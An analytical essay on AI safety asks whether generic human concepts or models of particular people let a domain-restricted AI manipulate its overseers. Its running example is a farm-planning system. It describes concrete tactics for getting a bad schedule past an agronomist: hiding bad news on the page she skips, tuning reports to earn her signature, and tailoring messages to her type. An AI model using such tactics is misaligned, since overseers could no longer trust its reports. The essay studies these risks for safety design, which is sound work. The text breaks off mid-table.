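# Generic human concepts in a task language versus models of particular people: which makes a restricted AI able to manipulate?

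## Kinds of human information a restricted system can hold

Some AI safety proposals limit what a system knows. Designers build a domain-restricted system for a single technical field, such as chip design or crop management, and keep most other knowledge out of it. Some of these proposals exclude knowledge of people in particular, on the reasoning that a system that cannot predict how people will react could hardly manipulate them. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online wiki on AI alignment, describes an AI that is very good with material objects but is not allowed to model minds beyond a short approved class of models. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay, calls for more research on designs that need no models of people at all.

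People tell a restricted system what to do in a task language, a fixed set of terms and rules for stating tasks. Ordinary words in that language, such as "weed" or "ripe", carry compressed information about what people care about. The question is whether that information supplies any of the capacity that manipulation needs, or whether the danger comes only from models of particular people that form at run time, when the finished system is in use. Those people are the system's users and its overseers, who check, approve or correct its work. Hardly anyone has argued the question in exactly this form, so the positions have to be assembled from texts on nearby questions: old work on how programs model their users, philosophy of language, and recent attempts to define manipulation by AI.

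### A farm and four words

Suppose a system plans weeding and irrigation for a vegetable farm. Every morning it takes in soil-moisture readings, camera images of the rows and a weather forecast. It produces a schedule for the weeding machines and water valves, and a short report explaining the schedule. A farm manager gives it tasks in sentences like "clear the weeds from the north field, water the crop until it is ripe, and flag any pest". An agronomist, the overseer, signs the schedule before any valve opens. The system's designers have given it no novels, web text or chat logs.

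None of those four words is purely botanical or zoological. Potatoes left over from last year that sprout among this year's carrots are weeds, but the same plants in a potato field are the crop. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, suggests that "weed" may turn out to be a less natural category than "chair", even though people make chairs and weeds grow by themselves. One of her tests for a natural kind is whether it supports prediction. If every sample of copper so far has conducted electricity, for example, the next one very likely will too. Weeds do poorly on this test because they have little in common except that some grower doesn't want them. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'*, wants philosophers to drop the label "natural kind" altogether because it obscures how far human interests shape many categories. If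 he is right, it will be hard to find a working vocabulary free of human interests, at least in agronomy.

People have to supply the boundary of "weed". The designers might give the system a table of unwanted species for each field, or a few thousand labelled photographs. The system can then apply the word to a seedling by leaf shape and location. An interest-based term is a word like this, whose boundary depends on human purposes but which can be applied without predicting anyone's thoughts.

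### From "weed" to the overseer's file

Interest-based terms are the bottom rung of a ladder of human information that the farm system could hold:

1. Interest-based terms, such as "crop", "weed" and "pest".
2. Facts about human bodies and needs: how heavy a crate one worker can lift, how long after spraying a field is safe to enter.
3. Response-dependent terms, which apply only if people would react in a certain way: a "reassuring" report, a "clear" map.
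4. Population models, which predict how people in general respond and are the same for every user. *Thoughts on Human Models* offers an example, a highly accurate predictor of human yes/no approval over descriptions of outcomes.
5. Models of types of people, with one set of predictions for agronomists and another for first-year managers.
6. Individual models, each about one person: this agronomist signs without opening the map if the report arrives after five.

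A human model is any part of a system that predicts what people think, want, approve or do, so everything from population models upward counts as one. Facts about bodies are harder to classify. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983), which argues for programs that adapt to each user, cites Fitts' law, on which the time a person needs to move a hand to a target is proportional to log₂(2A/w), where A is the distance to the target and w is its width. If the stop button of a weeding machine is 4 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres from the worker's hand, the logarithm is about 4.3. Doubling the width lowers it to 3.3, which cuts the time by nearly a quarter. Fitts' law is technically a human model because it predicts something people do, but it covers only arm movements, not what the worker believes or will agree to. Rich's other example, data on letter size and legibility, is a more borderline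 case because a designer could use it to print a warning that people can read or one they will miss.

Response-dependent terms mark the sharper break. To remove the weeds, the system compares each seedling with its table, without considering the agronomist's state of mind. To write a reassuring report, it has to pick one that would calm the reader, which it can't determine from the soil or the leaves. Mark Johnston coined the word "response-dependence" in 1989. Under his later formula, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, a thing is F, roughly, if and only if it tends to produce a certain response in people under certain conditions. The formula alone does not separate our two cases, because farmers' reactions line up with weeds as well. The cases differ in which side of the "if and only if" determines the other. The classic version of this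 question, in Plato's *Euthyphro*, is whether the gods love an action because it is pious or it is pious because they love it.

A practical test is whether a careful observer could still be wrong. An experienced farmer can examine a seedling closely in good light and still mistake it for a beet. But if a report has in fact calmed a reader, she cannot be mistaken in that way about whether it was reassuring to her.

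"Weed" is arguably a response-dependent concept, since a weed is a plant that people want gone. But the designers took that preference into account when they drew up the table, so the system can use the concept without a theory of the manager. If she decides that she likes dandelions, the system will keep pulling them up until someone gives it a new table.

"Ripe" falls between the two. People's taste decides what counts as a ripe tomato, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories*, a word like "red" can refer rigidly, picking out the same actual property even in circumstances where people would have reacted differently. Designers can treat "ripe" this way. They run a tasting panel once, find the sugar content and firmness at which the tasters say yes, and write those numbers into the task language. The system then needs no more information about people's minds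 to apply "ripe" than to apply "weed". Designers could try to fix "reassuring" in the same way, for example by defining it as "no red entries and a yield forecast within 5 percent of plan". That definition probably wouldn't work for long, because what calms an overseer, unlike the taste of sugar, changes with what she knows and fears. Once a report without red entries has misled her, such reports will stop calming her.

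The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* states the schema in terms of a subject S who would have response R, but leaves open whose reaction counts. Judging what is "reassuring" therefore requires a population model if S is people in general, and an individual model if S is the agronomist. A response-dependent term in the task language need not contain either model, but it creates a use for one.

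### Generic or particular, fixed or updated

The upper rungs have a long history in software. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) classifies user models by whether they describe one standard ("canonical") user or individual users, whether the user states the contents or the program infers them from behaviour, and whether they hold short-lived, specific facts or long-lasting, general ones. Rich also built Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels, which used the top three rungs in order. When a new user typed in his name, Grundy activated a default profile called ANY-PERSON, with middling values on almost every trait and low confidence in each. A man's name activated a further profile for men. Grundy then asked the user for a few words describing himself, which triggered more stereotypes, each a bundle of traits with values (mostly from −5 to +5) and confidence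 ratings from 0 to 1,000. It combined all of these profiles into a "user synopsis", the model of that one person.

Grundy used the synopsis to help select a novel and then to select which features of the novel to mention. Rich observed 23 people using the program. They said they might like 102 of the 141 suggestions made with the synopsis (72 percent). For comparison, Rich drew both books and features at random, and users said they might like 54 of those 114 suggestions (47 percent). The gain could therefore have come from better-chosen books, better-chosen descriptions, or both. This distinction matters a good deal for the question of manipulation, because choosing the description means choosing words for their effect on a particular reader.

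In *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988), Kass and Finin complained that Rich's second dimension mixes how a program acquires its model with whether the model can change during a session. They separated whether a model is generic or individual from whether it is static or dynamic. The contrast between human concepts in a task language and models of particular people similarly combines these two properties by pairing "generic" with "fixed" and "particular" with "updated at run time", although all four combinations exist.

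| | Fixed before use | Updated at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The table of weeds; a predictor of managers' approval that the designers train once and then freeze | The same predictor, if it learns each week from every manager's verdicts; Grundy's profile of men |
| Particular | A stored dossier: notes on the agronomist's habits that the designers load before the first day | A record of the agronomist's verdicts that grows with every schedule; Grundy's user synopsis |

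A rule against learning at run time would not remove a dossier the system already holds. The program Grundy saved its synopsis of each user to a file at the end of a session and read it back when the user returned. It therefore had a model of that particular person before he had typed anything but his name.

A rule against files on individuals has a different gap, because a generic profile can come to describe particular people. Grundy's profile of men initially predicted that they like fast, suspenseful books. After about twenty users, the values for pace and suspense had both dropped considerably, because the men who used it were intellectuals who liked philosophical novels and classics. This may not matter much on a large platform, but our farm has one manager and one agronomist, so a "population" model that learns from all their verdicts is a model of two people. A system can also hold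 information about one person temporarily. Kass and Finin list systems that start each conversation from the same generic model, use it to infer the goals of whoever is typing, and discard the result at the end. Until then, the system holds information about that person.

### What manipulation requires

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no agreed definition of manipulation by AI and instead describes it along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

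Informally, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Causal influence diagrams make this definition exact. They are graphs with arrows from a system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to its reward. The incentive exists if some path from decision to reward runs through a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Suppose training rewards the farm system for each schedule the agronomist signs. The path then runs from the wording of the report to her opinion of the schedule, then to her signature and the reward. Rewarding harvest instead of signatures does not remove the incentive, because no valve opens until she signs. A path still runs from the report through her signature to the water and on to the harvest. Even with this incentive, the system may have had too little data or training to act on it.

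Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which does not imply that it is conscious. Under Ashton's definition, one of several they report, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Of these conditions, foresight is the one that involves knowledge of people.

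Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. If she is aware, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when she assents and coercion when she does not. They have the most difficulty with harm, because any line between good and bad influence depends on somebody's values. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, and people disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

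Later writers weigh these axes differently. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes covertness central and requires both that the system steer the user covertly and that its objective be hidden from her. Suppose the agronomist on the farm knows that signatures earn reward but has not noticed that every report puts its worst news on the last page. The method is hidden but the objective is not, so the 2026 definition excludes the case. I think, as most overseers would, that a definition of manipulation should include it, and the broader notion of covertness in Carroll and colleagues does cover it.

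Here, a system manipulates people when it covertly influences what they believe, want or do, in a regular pattern that its incentives favour, and in a way they would not endorse if they understood it. The regular pattern stands in for intent and excludes one-off accidents. The definition uses lack of endorsement instead of harm, mainly because one can ask people what they endorse. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest asking users of recommender systems, the programs that choose what a feed or video site shows, how they would like to be influenced and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change. They add that this approach still involves some value judgements, as does the definition used here.

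To manipulate people in practice, a system needs a channel to them, a prediction of their response, and a reward for getting that response. The farm system's obvious channel is its report, though the order of items in the schedule might also work. The reward can come through signatures or harvests, as described above. The prediction can be simple. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that angry posts spread on social media partly because recommenders learned to detect features such as whether a post provokes anger, and ranked those posts higher. A recommender can do that using only a correlation between a feature of the text and clicks, without any account of what anger is. The farm system would have a similarly simple prediction if it learned in training that reports opening with "no action needed" get signed.

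A very small program can also make quite elaborate predictions. Kass and Finin describe IMP, a 1980s system that answered questions about an apartment for rent. Its designer could give it a bias for or against the apartment. Before answering, IMP simulated how a candidate answer would change the user's opinion of the apartment, then chose additions and qualifiers that suited its bias while appearing objective. It had both the channel and the prediction, and its hand-set preference served the role that reward serves in a trained system.

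### Bits about what

One more term will be needed, because much of the argument about human information turns on how much of it a system holds. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Y is known. An example takes two lines:

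- The agronomist signs half of all schedules, so her next verdict carries 1 bit of uncertainty.
- A clue that always gives the verdict away shares 1 bit with it, a clue that is right nine times in ten shares about 0.53 bits, and a coin toss shares none.

*Thoughts on Human Models* uses mutual information to express its central worry, that a system built with human models produces outputs that share more information with the human judgement meant to check them. But mutual information is measured between two specific variables, so we can't say how much information a system has about people without specifying which facts about them we mean. The farm's table of weeds may share a lot of information with what the farm sells and almost none with whether the agronomist will sign a schedule whose report opens with good news. A log of her past signatures could easily share a lot with whether she will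 sign and almost none with what the farm sells.

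## The view that any human information in the task is a hazard

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the broadest case against human information. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on AI safety. They discuss artificial general intelligence, which would be far more capable than a farm planner, but most of their reasoning also applies to weaker systems.

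Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan or finding that it looks good. The agronomist on our farm wants a healthy crop in August, but on a given morning she has only an eight-page report and a few minutes to judge whether she will get one. A human model, as Kumar and Garrabrant use the term, is a model of this judging process, and it predicts what she will approve.

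Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A mass transit system, for example, is hard to specify without referring to the people who will ride it, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. By that standard, the essay's concern extends to ordinary vocabulary such as "weed", which carries a great deal of information about human motivations even though a table of weeds doesn't predict anyone's approval.

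They also ask for more or less a task language. Without human models, they say, either humans or systems that don't model humans must turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on people. The farm's designers did this when they drew up the table, which still reflects the growers' wishes.

MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) quoted the essay's advice that designers should model people very well or not at all, and should choose early. If every task leaks some human information, no useful design can be free of it, so "not at all" can only apply to human models. It then matters which arguments against human models also count against a table of weeds.

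### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that human models make an AI's work harder to check. For example, engineers might ask an AI to design a city's transit system and first test it on invented cities, where its designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. This is fair evidence that the designs are good if the system has no human models. But a system that has them may have partly fitted its designs to the people who approve them, so a bad design could still pass. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the essay in the Alignment Newsletter in April 2019, compares human approval to a test set, which is data that engineers hold back from training so that they can check a system on something it has not been fitted to.

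To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the system could produce any of 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and the auditor sees one at random. Good designs look good to her 90 percent of the time and bad designs 10 percent of the time. On average, 90 good designs and 90 bad ones would pass, so a design that passes is good with probability 0.5. Knowledge of the domain might raise the number of good designs to 500. Knowledge of appearances might leave that number at 100 but make half of the bad designs look good.

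| What the system has learned | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Share of all designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 90 | 90 | 18% | 0.50 |
| The domain | 450 | 50 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Appearances | 90 | 450 | 54% | 0.17 |
| Both | 450 | 250 | 70% | 0.64 |

The odds that a passing design is good equal the odds before the audit multiplied by the ratio of a good design's chance of passing to a bad one's. At the start, the odds before the audit are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a passing design has even odds of being good. Domain knowledge improves the odds before the audit. Knowledge of appearances leaves those odds unchanged but cuts the ratio from 9 to 1.8. If it made bad designs pass as often as good ones, the ratio would be 1 and the audit would be worthless.

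An overseer who sees her approval rate climb from 18 percent to about half cannot tell from that alone whether the system has learned more about transit or more about her. Designs pass 50 percent of the time in the first case and 54 percent in the second, but a passing design is five times as likely to be good in the first.

A capable system would probably have both kinds of knowledge, as in the last row. Its passing designs are better than those of the system that learned nothing, so people may well prefer to use it. But the check raises the chance that one of its designs is good only from 0.5 to 0.64, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for a system with domain knowledge alone.

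The essay measures the loss by the mutual information between outputs and human judgement, which is too coarse for our purposes. Shah pointed out in a comment on the essay that a system whose work people approve of must have some information about what they prefer, or it would not pass a sensible audit. The harmful part is the information that the system's outputs share with the auditor's verdict beyond what the quality of the work explains.

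"Weed" mostly supplies domain knowledge. Without the table, the weeding machine would pull up carrots as readily as thistles, so the table raises the number of good schedules without making bad ones look better. "Reassuring", however, supplies knowledge of how things appear to people. Making a report reassuring does not improve irrigation, but a system that can do so will get more bad schedules past the agronomist.

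A system can use the concept "clear" to reveal a problem or to hide it. If it knows how agronomists misread maps, it could draw one on which a dry row stands out. If only 2 percent of bad designs then looked good, instead of 10 percent, a design that passed would be good with probability 0.83. The system could also use the same knowledge to draw a map on which an agronomist misses the dry row.

Even the concept "weed" can slightly weaken an audit if the agronomist inspects the field using the same table of weeds as the machine. Suppose the table wrongly lists a clover that the manager sowed to feed the soil. The machine pulls up the clover, and the agronomist marks the row as clean. Because both relied on the same wrong entry, her approval is weaker evidence than it seems. But nobody has manipulated her, and a second inspector without the table would catch the mistake.

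Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not fully protect the audit. When a design fails, engineers revise the system until a version passes. Some of their changes will only make the design look better, and the audit cannot fully separate these from real fixes. On the farm, the designers might try several report layouts during spring trials and keep the one that drew the fewest complaints. That layout may have drawn so few because it put the bad news where nobody looked, in which case the system would have a misleading report without any model of its readers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because it acts only between versions, and I see no reason to disagree.

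### Bugs and nearby designs

Programmers make mistakes, and a faulty system will use its knowledge in ways they did not intend. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want that knowledge to contain little information about human preferences. In their toy example, the sign of the objective is reversed, so a system meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy people's preferences would work to frustrate them. In the worst cases from Shah's summary, a badly faulty system without human models might pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, and drive people extinct because they are in the way, while one with human models might pursue human suffering itself.

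This argument applies to the vocabulary much more directly than the audit argument does, because it concerns what people want rather than how they judge. If a bug reverses the sign of the table of weeds, the machine pulls up the carrots and leaves the thistles, and the farm loses a season. Reversing a fact about human bodies is worse. If the bug reverses the rule for how long workers must stay out of a field after spraying, the schedule sends them in while the poison is fresh. Both faults are good reasons to limit human information to what the task requires, but neither changes what anyone believes or wants, so this part of the case is about accidents and doesn't bear on manipulation.

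Kumar and Garrabrant think a bug could also lead to manipulation. A good psychological model of people would help a system work out which mistakes they might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond to different behaviour. They also claim that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", the range of possible systems arranged by how much they resemble one another. If so, a small error can turn one into the other. Suppose the farm's designers add a predictor of the agronomist's verdict so that the system can warn the manager about schedules she is likely to reject. Without any change, the same predictor could be used to rank ten versions of a report by how likely she is to sign them.

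The table of weeds, by contrast, holds no prediction of anyone's response, so a programmer could not turn it into a forecast of whether she would sign by changing a line of code. Somebody would have to add data about her, or the system would have to gather it. Shah disagreed with much of the essay but accepted its point about manipulation, which is its most relevant argument here. That argument applies to response-dependent terms, because they create a use for predictions of people's responses, and to the human models that supply those predictions.

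The essay raises three further concerns that have less to do with vocabulary. Outsiders could control a system by threatening whatever it values. A detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. A system that models people, who pursue goals, might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk. The last two concerns depend on the system simulating something like a person, which a list of plants does not involve.

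### A line that overseers can police

Garrabrant later decided that the essay had left out his best reason. In a conversation with Shah, published in August 2021, he explained that his main concern was how hard it would be for someone inspecting a system's internals to tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them. This mattered more to him than the chance that a system would slip from one into the other. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might be able to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate its overseers from one using its model of them legitimately.

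If he is right, designers should forbid all reasoning about people, not just the harmful kind. Exam halls ban phones for a similar reason, since an invigilator can see a phone on the desk but can't see whether the candidate is checking the time or reading the answers. A ban on reasoning about people would also exclude some harmless reasoning, which is acceptable as long as the AI can still do enough useful work.

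This position is stronger than the one in the essay because it requires only that the dangerous reasoning about people look like the rest, not that most such reasoning be dangerous. But it depends on the first line staying clear, and a vocabulary full of human interests might blur that line.

If the designers had a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the system's internal calculations shared mutual information with facts about people, it would go off every time the system used the word "weed", because the table reflects what growers want. In the discussion after the conversation, a listener similarly objected that mutual information was too low a bar. He wanted to count only the information that remains after allowing for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant mutual information as the actual test, and that the right concept might not exist yet.

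A fixed vocabulary lets designers do part of this. They wrote the table, so they know what human information it contains and can allow for it. They could test whether the system's internal state predicts the agronomist's verdict better than the table, soil readings and schedule quality do together. If it does, the system has probably learned something about her that nobody meant to give it. A closed list of interest-based terms therefore leaves Garrabrant's first line roughly unchanged.

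Response-dependent terms such as "reassuring" do blur the line, because the system has to consider a reader to apply them. Even one such term would make the monitor go off during proper work, and overseers would then have to judge which calculations about the reader were honest. Garrabrant thinks they cannot make that judgement.

The farm system's task already includes a human concept, though a less conspicuous one than "reassuring". The system has to write a report *explaining* the schedule, and an explanation works only if somebody understands it. Designers who wanted to keep human concepts out of the task could replace the explanation with a form that lists each valve, its opening time, the litres of water and the sensor reading that triggered it. The agronomist would then have to work out some of the reasons herself, which would slow her down on a busy morning.

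Excluding human information may also make a system's internals harder to inspect, because a system that has to discover how to reason without human guidance may reason in ways that people find hard to follow. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk, but was unsure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah, who thinks the task mostly determines how much a system models people, was more optimistic about oversight and preferred to improve it. The problem is probably small for irrigation, since people can write down most of the planning method themselves. It would be much larger for a system meant to make new discoveries in physics.

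### What a system loses without the bits

Shah made his main objection to the essay in a comment on it and repeated it in the Alignment Newsletter. He argues that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, so a system needs a lot of information from them about what to do. A system that understands all that information must have a human model, though perhaps an implicit one. Without one, he says, the system will not be very useful, and people will build something else instead.

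In his comment, he measures this information in bits. The system could initially behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit about what people want halves the number that remain. Singling out one behaviour among a million takes about 20 bits. A general instruction such as "prefer plans with little impact on the world" supplies relatively few bits. On this account, the most useful system is the one that obtains the most bits and interprets them correctly, so limiting what a system knows about people's wishes also limits how well it can serve them.

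Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded much of this. They write that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use, and that explicit specifications are fragile because people leave out things they care about. A farm manager who asks for a field without weeds may not think to add that the machine should spare the hedge. The disagreement is mainly about whether avoiding human models is worth the loss in usefulness. That loss varies by field, as Shah accepts. In the 2021 conversation, he named AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI can do some excellent science without modelling people. He would still bet against training a system to reason well about science in general that way.

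### Bits about wants and bits about errors

The essay's distinction between what people want and how they judge supports a reply to Shah that Kumar and Garrabrant do not make themselves. Shah's count combines bits about what people want, which help a system find good behaviour, with bits about their errors of judgement, which help it find behaviour that passes inspection whether or not it is good. In the audit example, information about wants raises the number of good designs, while information about errors raises the share of bad designs that get through.

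The farm example shows that the total amount of human information matters little. Suppose the table has a yes or no for each of 200 species in each of five fields, which gives at most 1,000 bits about what the growers want. Suppose also that the agronomist always skips the same one of the report's eight pages. If each page is equally likely to be the skipped one, identifying it takes only 3 bits. A system with those 3 bits and an incentive to get her signature can report the broken pump on that page. The 1,000 bits in the table would not help it do that. A system can therefore understand a great deal of what people want in one domain without having a human model, if a human model means something that predicts their responses.

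This seems to me a good answer for words whose boundaries people have fixed in advance, such as "weed", "crop" and "pest", or "ripe" once a tasting panel has defined it by sugar content and firmness. The designers keep the information that makes the system useful and leave out what would help it get around the overseer.

The answer is much weaker for a system that learns what people want by watching them. Suppose the designers drop the table and train the system on video of farm workers weeding. The workers clear the rows near the gate thoroughly but miss many thistles at the far end because they are tired by then. If the system treats everything they do as intended, it will conclude that thistles are welcome at the far end. To recognise the missed thistles as mistakes, it needs an account of when tired people stop noticing things, which would also help anyone who wanted to hide something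 from them.

The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes this as a general difficulty for value learning, the attempt to have AI systems infer human values from data. Such a system needs a model that separates behaviour that serves people's values from behaviour that is just a mistake, which seems hard, according to the review. Shah and three colleagues wrote a 2019 paper on whether a system could learn people's biases instead of relying on its designers' assumptions about them, and he discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2020). Such research may well make systems better at finding out what people want, but if it succeeds, the system will also have a model of how they make mistakes.

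Some human preferences are about errors. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that people prefer not to be mistaken about the quality of a design, and especially not to be fooled about it. An agronomist might reasonably ask the system to warn her when she has misread a schedule, which it can't do reliably without some idea of how she misreads schedules. No table can include this preference without also including information about her mistakes, so designers have to choose between protecting her from her own errors and keeping information about them out of the system.

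The reply also assumes that a system given information about what people want cannot infer what errors they make. That assumption becomes less safe as systems become more capable. For the farm planner, it holds as long as people separate the two kinds of information by hand. Somebody has to decide all 1,000 entries in the table, and decide them again when the manager changes her crops, which is tedious. Using video of the workers would take less effort.

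## The view that the danger lies in models of particular people

The farm's designers write every entry in the table of weeds themselves to keep information about people's errors out of the system. On a rival view, they need not be so careful, because the danger begins when the system has a model of the particular agronomist who signs its schedules. On this view, words such as "weed" are harmless, and a rough idea of how people in general behave is mostly harmless too.

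Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a design that permits some models of people and forbids others, and Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, described one that avoids the subject of people altogether. In control theory, there is a limit to what a controller can achieve without observing the thing it controls. The distinction between people in general and particular people is a reconstruction from these ideas.

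### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky described the behaviorist genie on Arbital. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and this one may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It is named after the behaviorists, psychologists such as B. F. Skinner who avoided talk of what goes on inside a mind. Yudkowsky worried that an AI without this restriction might manipulate its programmers. He also worried that a detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, that an AI that understands minds might improve its own, and that it might start reasoning about hostile superintelligences far away.

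He sketched two ways to build it. In the first, an AI that may be able to rewrite itself detects when a problem is about to become one about minds, and hands that problem to an approved model. On the farm, "when will the workers finish the north field?" would go to a formula such as "one worker clears 40 metres of row an hour", and the system could not consider anyone's mood to improve the answer. In the second, the AI cannot improve itself, its designers know every algorithm it runs, and human monitors, who would never approve "ways to win over the agronomist", must approve each new subject before the AI starts thinking about it.

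Coarse models of people are acceptable in this design because the dangers on Yudkowsky's list come from sufficiently advanced models. A planner that works around people also needs some expectation of what they will do, at least to avoid opening a valve on them. His stated test for approved models is that they are clearly not sapient. That test addresses the worry about conscious models but does little to prevent manipulation, since IMP, the program that slanted its answers about an apartment, was not sapient either.

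Yudkowsky added a possible exception for the programmers. The AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. With such a model, the farm system could work out that a manager who asks for a clear field still wants her hedge, without knowing anything about how she reads a report. The exception is awkward for the view in this section because it allows the most detailed models of the people the system has most reason to influence. It is safe only if designers can let the system model what those people intend without also modeling how they respond.

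He later returned to the idea in fiction, in a list of principles for an AI that would carry out a single task without destroying the world. He mentioned in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he was writing the list, and another user reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Under its rule of behaviorism, the AI must not model other minds "in predictively-accurate detail". Under a separate rule, conceptual legibility, the AI should think as far as possible in concepts that its operators could describe briefly in their own terms, so that they can inspect its reasoning.

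These two rules together come closer to the view than anything in the Arbital entry. Under them, human concepts inside the machine are a safeguard and accurate models of the humans are a hazard. The list also gives a reason why too few human concepts could be dangerous. If operators cannot follow a plan directly, the AI has to send them some string of words that puts their brains into a state called "understanding", and Yudkowsky regards that as obviously dangerous. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists a version of this as an open problem, namely how an AI can explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever makes them feel that it explained well. For example, a farm system that plans with 400 unnamed features of leaf images would have to find words that satisfy the agronomist, whereas one that plans in terms of weeds, rows and valves can show her its plan.

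Yudkowsky still draws a different line from the one this view needs, because he restricts detailed models rather than models of particular people. Almost any cap on detail would allow "The agronomist signs without opening the map if the report arrives after five", which is a single sentence about one person. The cap would stop an extremely detailed predictor of approval trained on a million strangers, even though that predictor isn't about anyone in particular.

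### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, restricts the AI's subject matter instead. His STEM AI trains only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. This excludes conversation, news, fiction and everything else people write about each other. Engineers also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure it isn't thinking about anything outside those problems.

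Hubinger claims only that such a system could not trick people to nearly the same extent as one with complex models of human behaviour. He doesn't discuss whether words such as "ripe" in a problem statement would weaken that protection, or distinguish people in general from particular people. A natural extension of his proposal is that such words would do no harm, since engineering problems always involve somebody's purposes.

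But the farm system is more exposed to this danger than a STEM AI, because it writes to the same agronomist every morning and finds out whether she signed. A program that solves a protein structure can stop once it has delivered the structure.

### Fixed plans and feedback

A fixed vocabulary is the same whoever is on duty, so the system cannot learn from it whether the agronomist or her deputy will read today's report, whether the reader distrusts the soil sensors or the weather forecast, or whether yesterday's message worked. With only this vocabulary, the system can at best find one effective message and keep sending it.

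Engineers call this open-loop control. A lawn sprinkler on a timer, for example, runs even when it is raining. A sprinkler with a moisture sensor uses closed-loop, or feedback, control because it measures how wet the lawn is and acts on the result.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much the measurement can be worth. They treat control as reducing uncertainty about the state in which something ends up, and count the reduction in bits. Their first theorem covers controllers that act without looking. Some single action always does at least as well as any random mixture of actions, so such a controller gains nothing by varying what it does. Their second theorem covers feedback:

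ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the controller's state C. Each bit that the controller learns about X can therefore increase the reduction in uncertainty by at most one bit.

In their simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Whatever the controller does without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be in either position afterwards. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can put the switch at 1 every time.

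People might be like that switch. A cheerful opening, for example, might reassure trusting readers but make suspicious ones check every page. A system with no information about which kind of reader it has will gain little from cheerfulness, however much information it has about readers in general. Touchette and Lloyd also observe that controllers relying only on a system's statistics usually do badly when there is noise, because they cannot adjust in time. A population model of agronomists consists of statistics of this kind.

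But the controller needs to check the switch only because, whichever action it takes, the final position depends on the starting one. Touchette and Lloyd point out that it would not need this information if it had an action that led to the same state from different starting states, such as a button that always sets the switch to 1. The argument from control therefore depends on whether messages to people work more like the flip or more like the button. If almost everyone signs a report that opens with "no action needed", that opening works like the button, and the system can almost always get a signature without a model of the particular reader.

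The theorems are also about entropy and set no limit on how often an agronomist signs, so they support the view only by analogy. Still, one result in the longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* carries over well. Once a feedback controller has taken its measurement, it acts like an open-loop controller with a better estimate of the state. Similarly, a model of an individual can be a population model that the system has updated on that person's behaviour, and need not be a separate component that designers could find and remove.

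### What knowing the person adds

Success rates are a more direct measure than entropy. Let s(m, p) be the probability that message m gets person p to do what the system is after. The value of individual knowledge is then

V = average over p of [max over m of s(m, p)] − max over m of [average over p of s(m, p)]

The first term is the expected success when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the expected success when everyone gets the same message, chosen to work best overall. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. It is never negative, because a system that has a model of each person can still send them all the same message, and it is zero when one message works best on everyone.

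Suppose there are two equally common types of agronomist, and the system wants a signature on a bad schedule.

| | Type A signs | Type B signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Message 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
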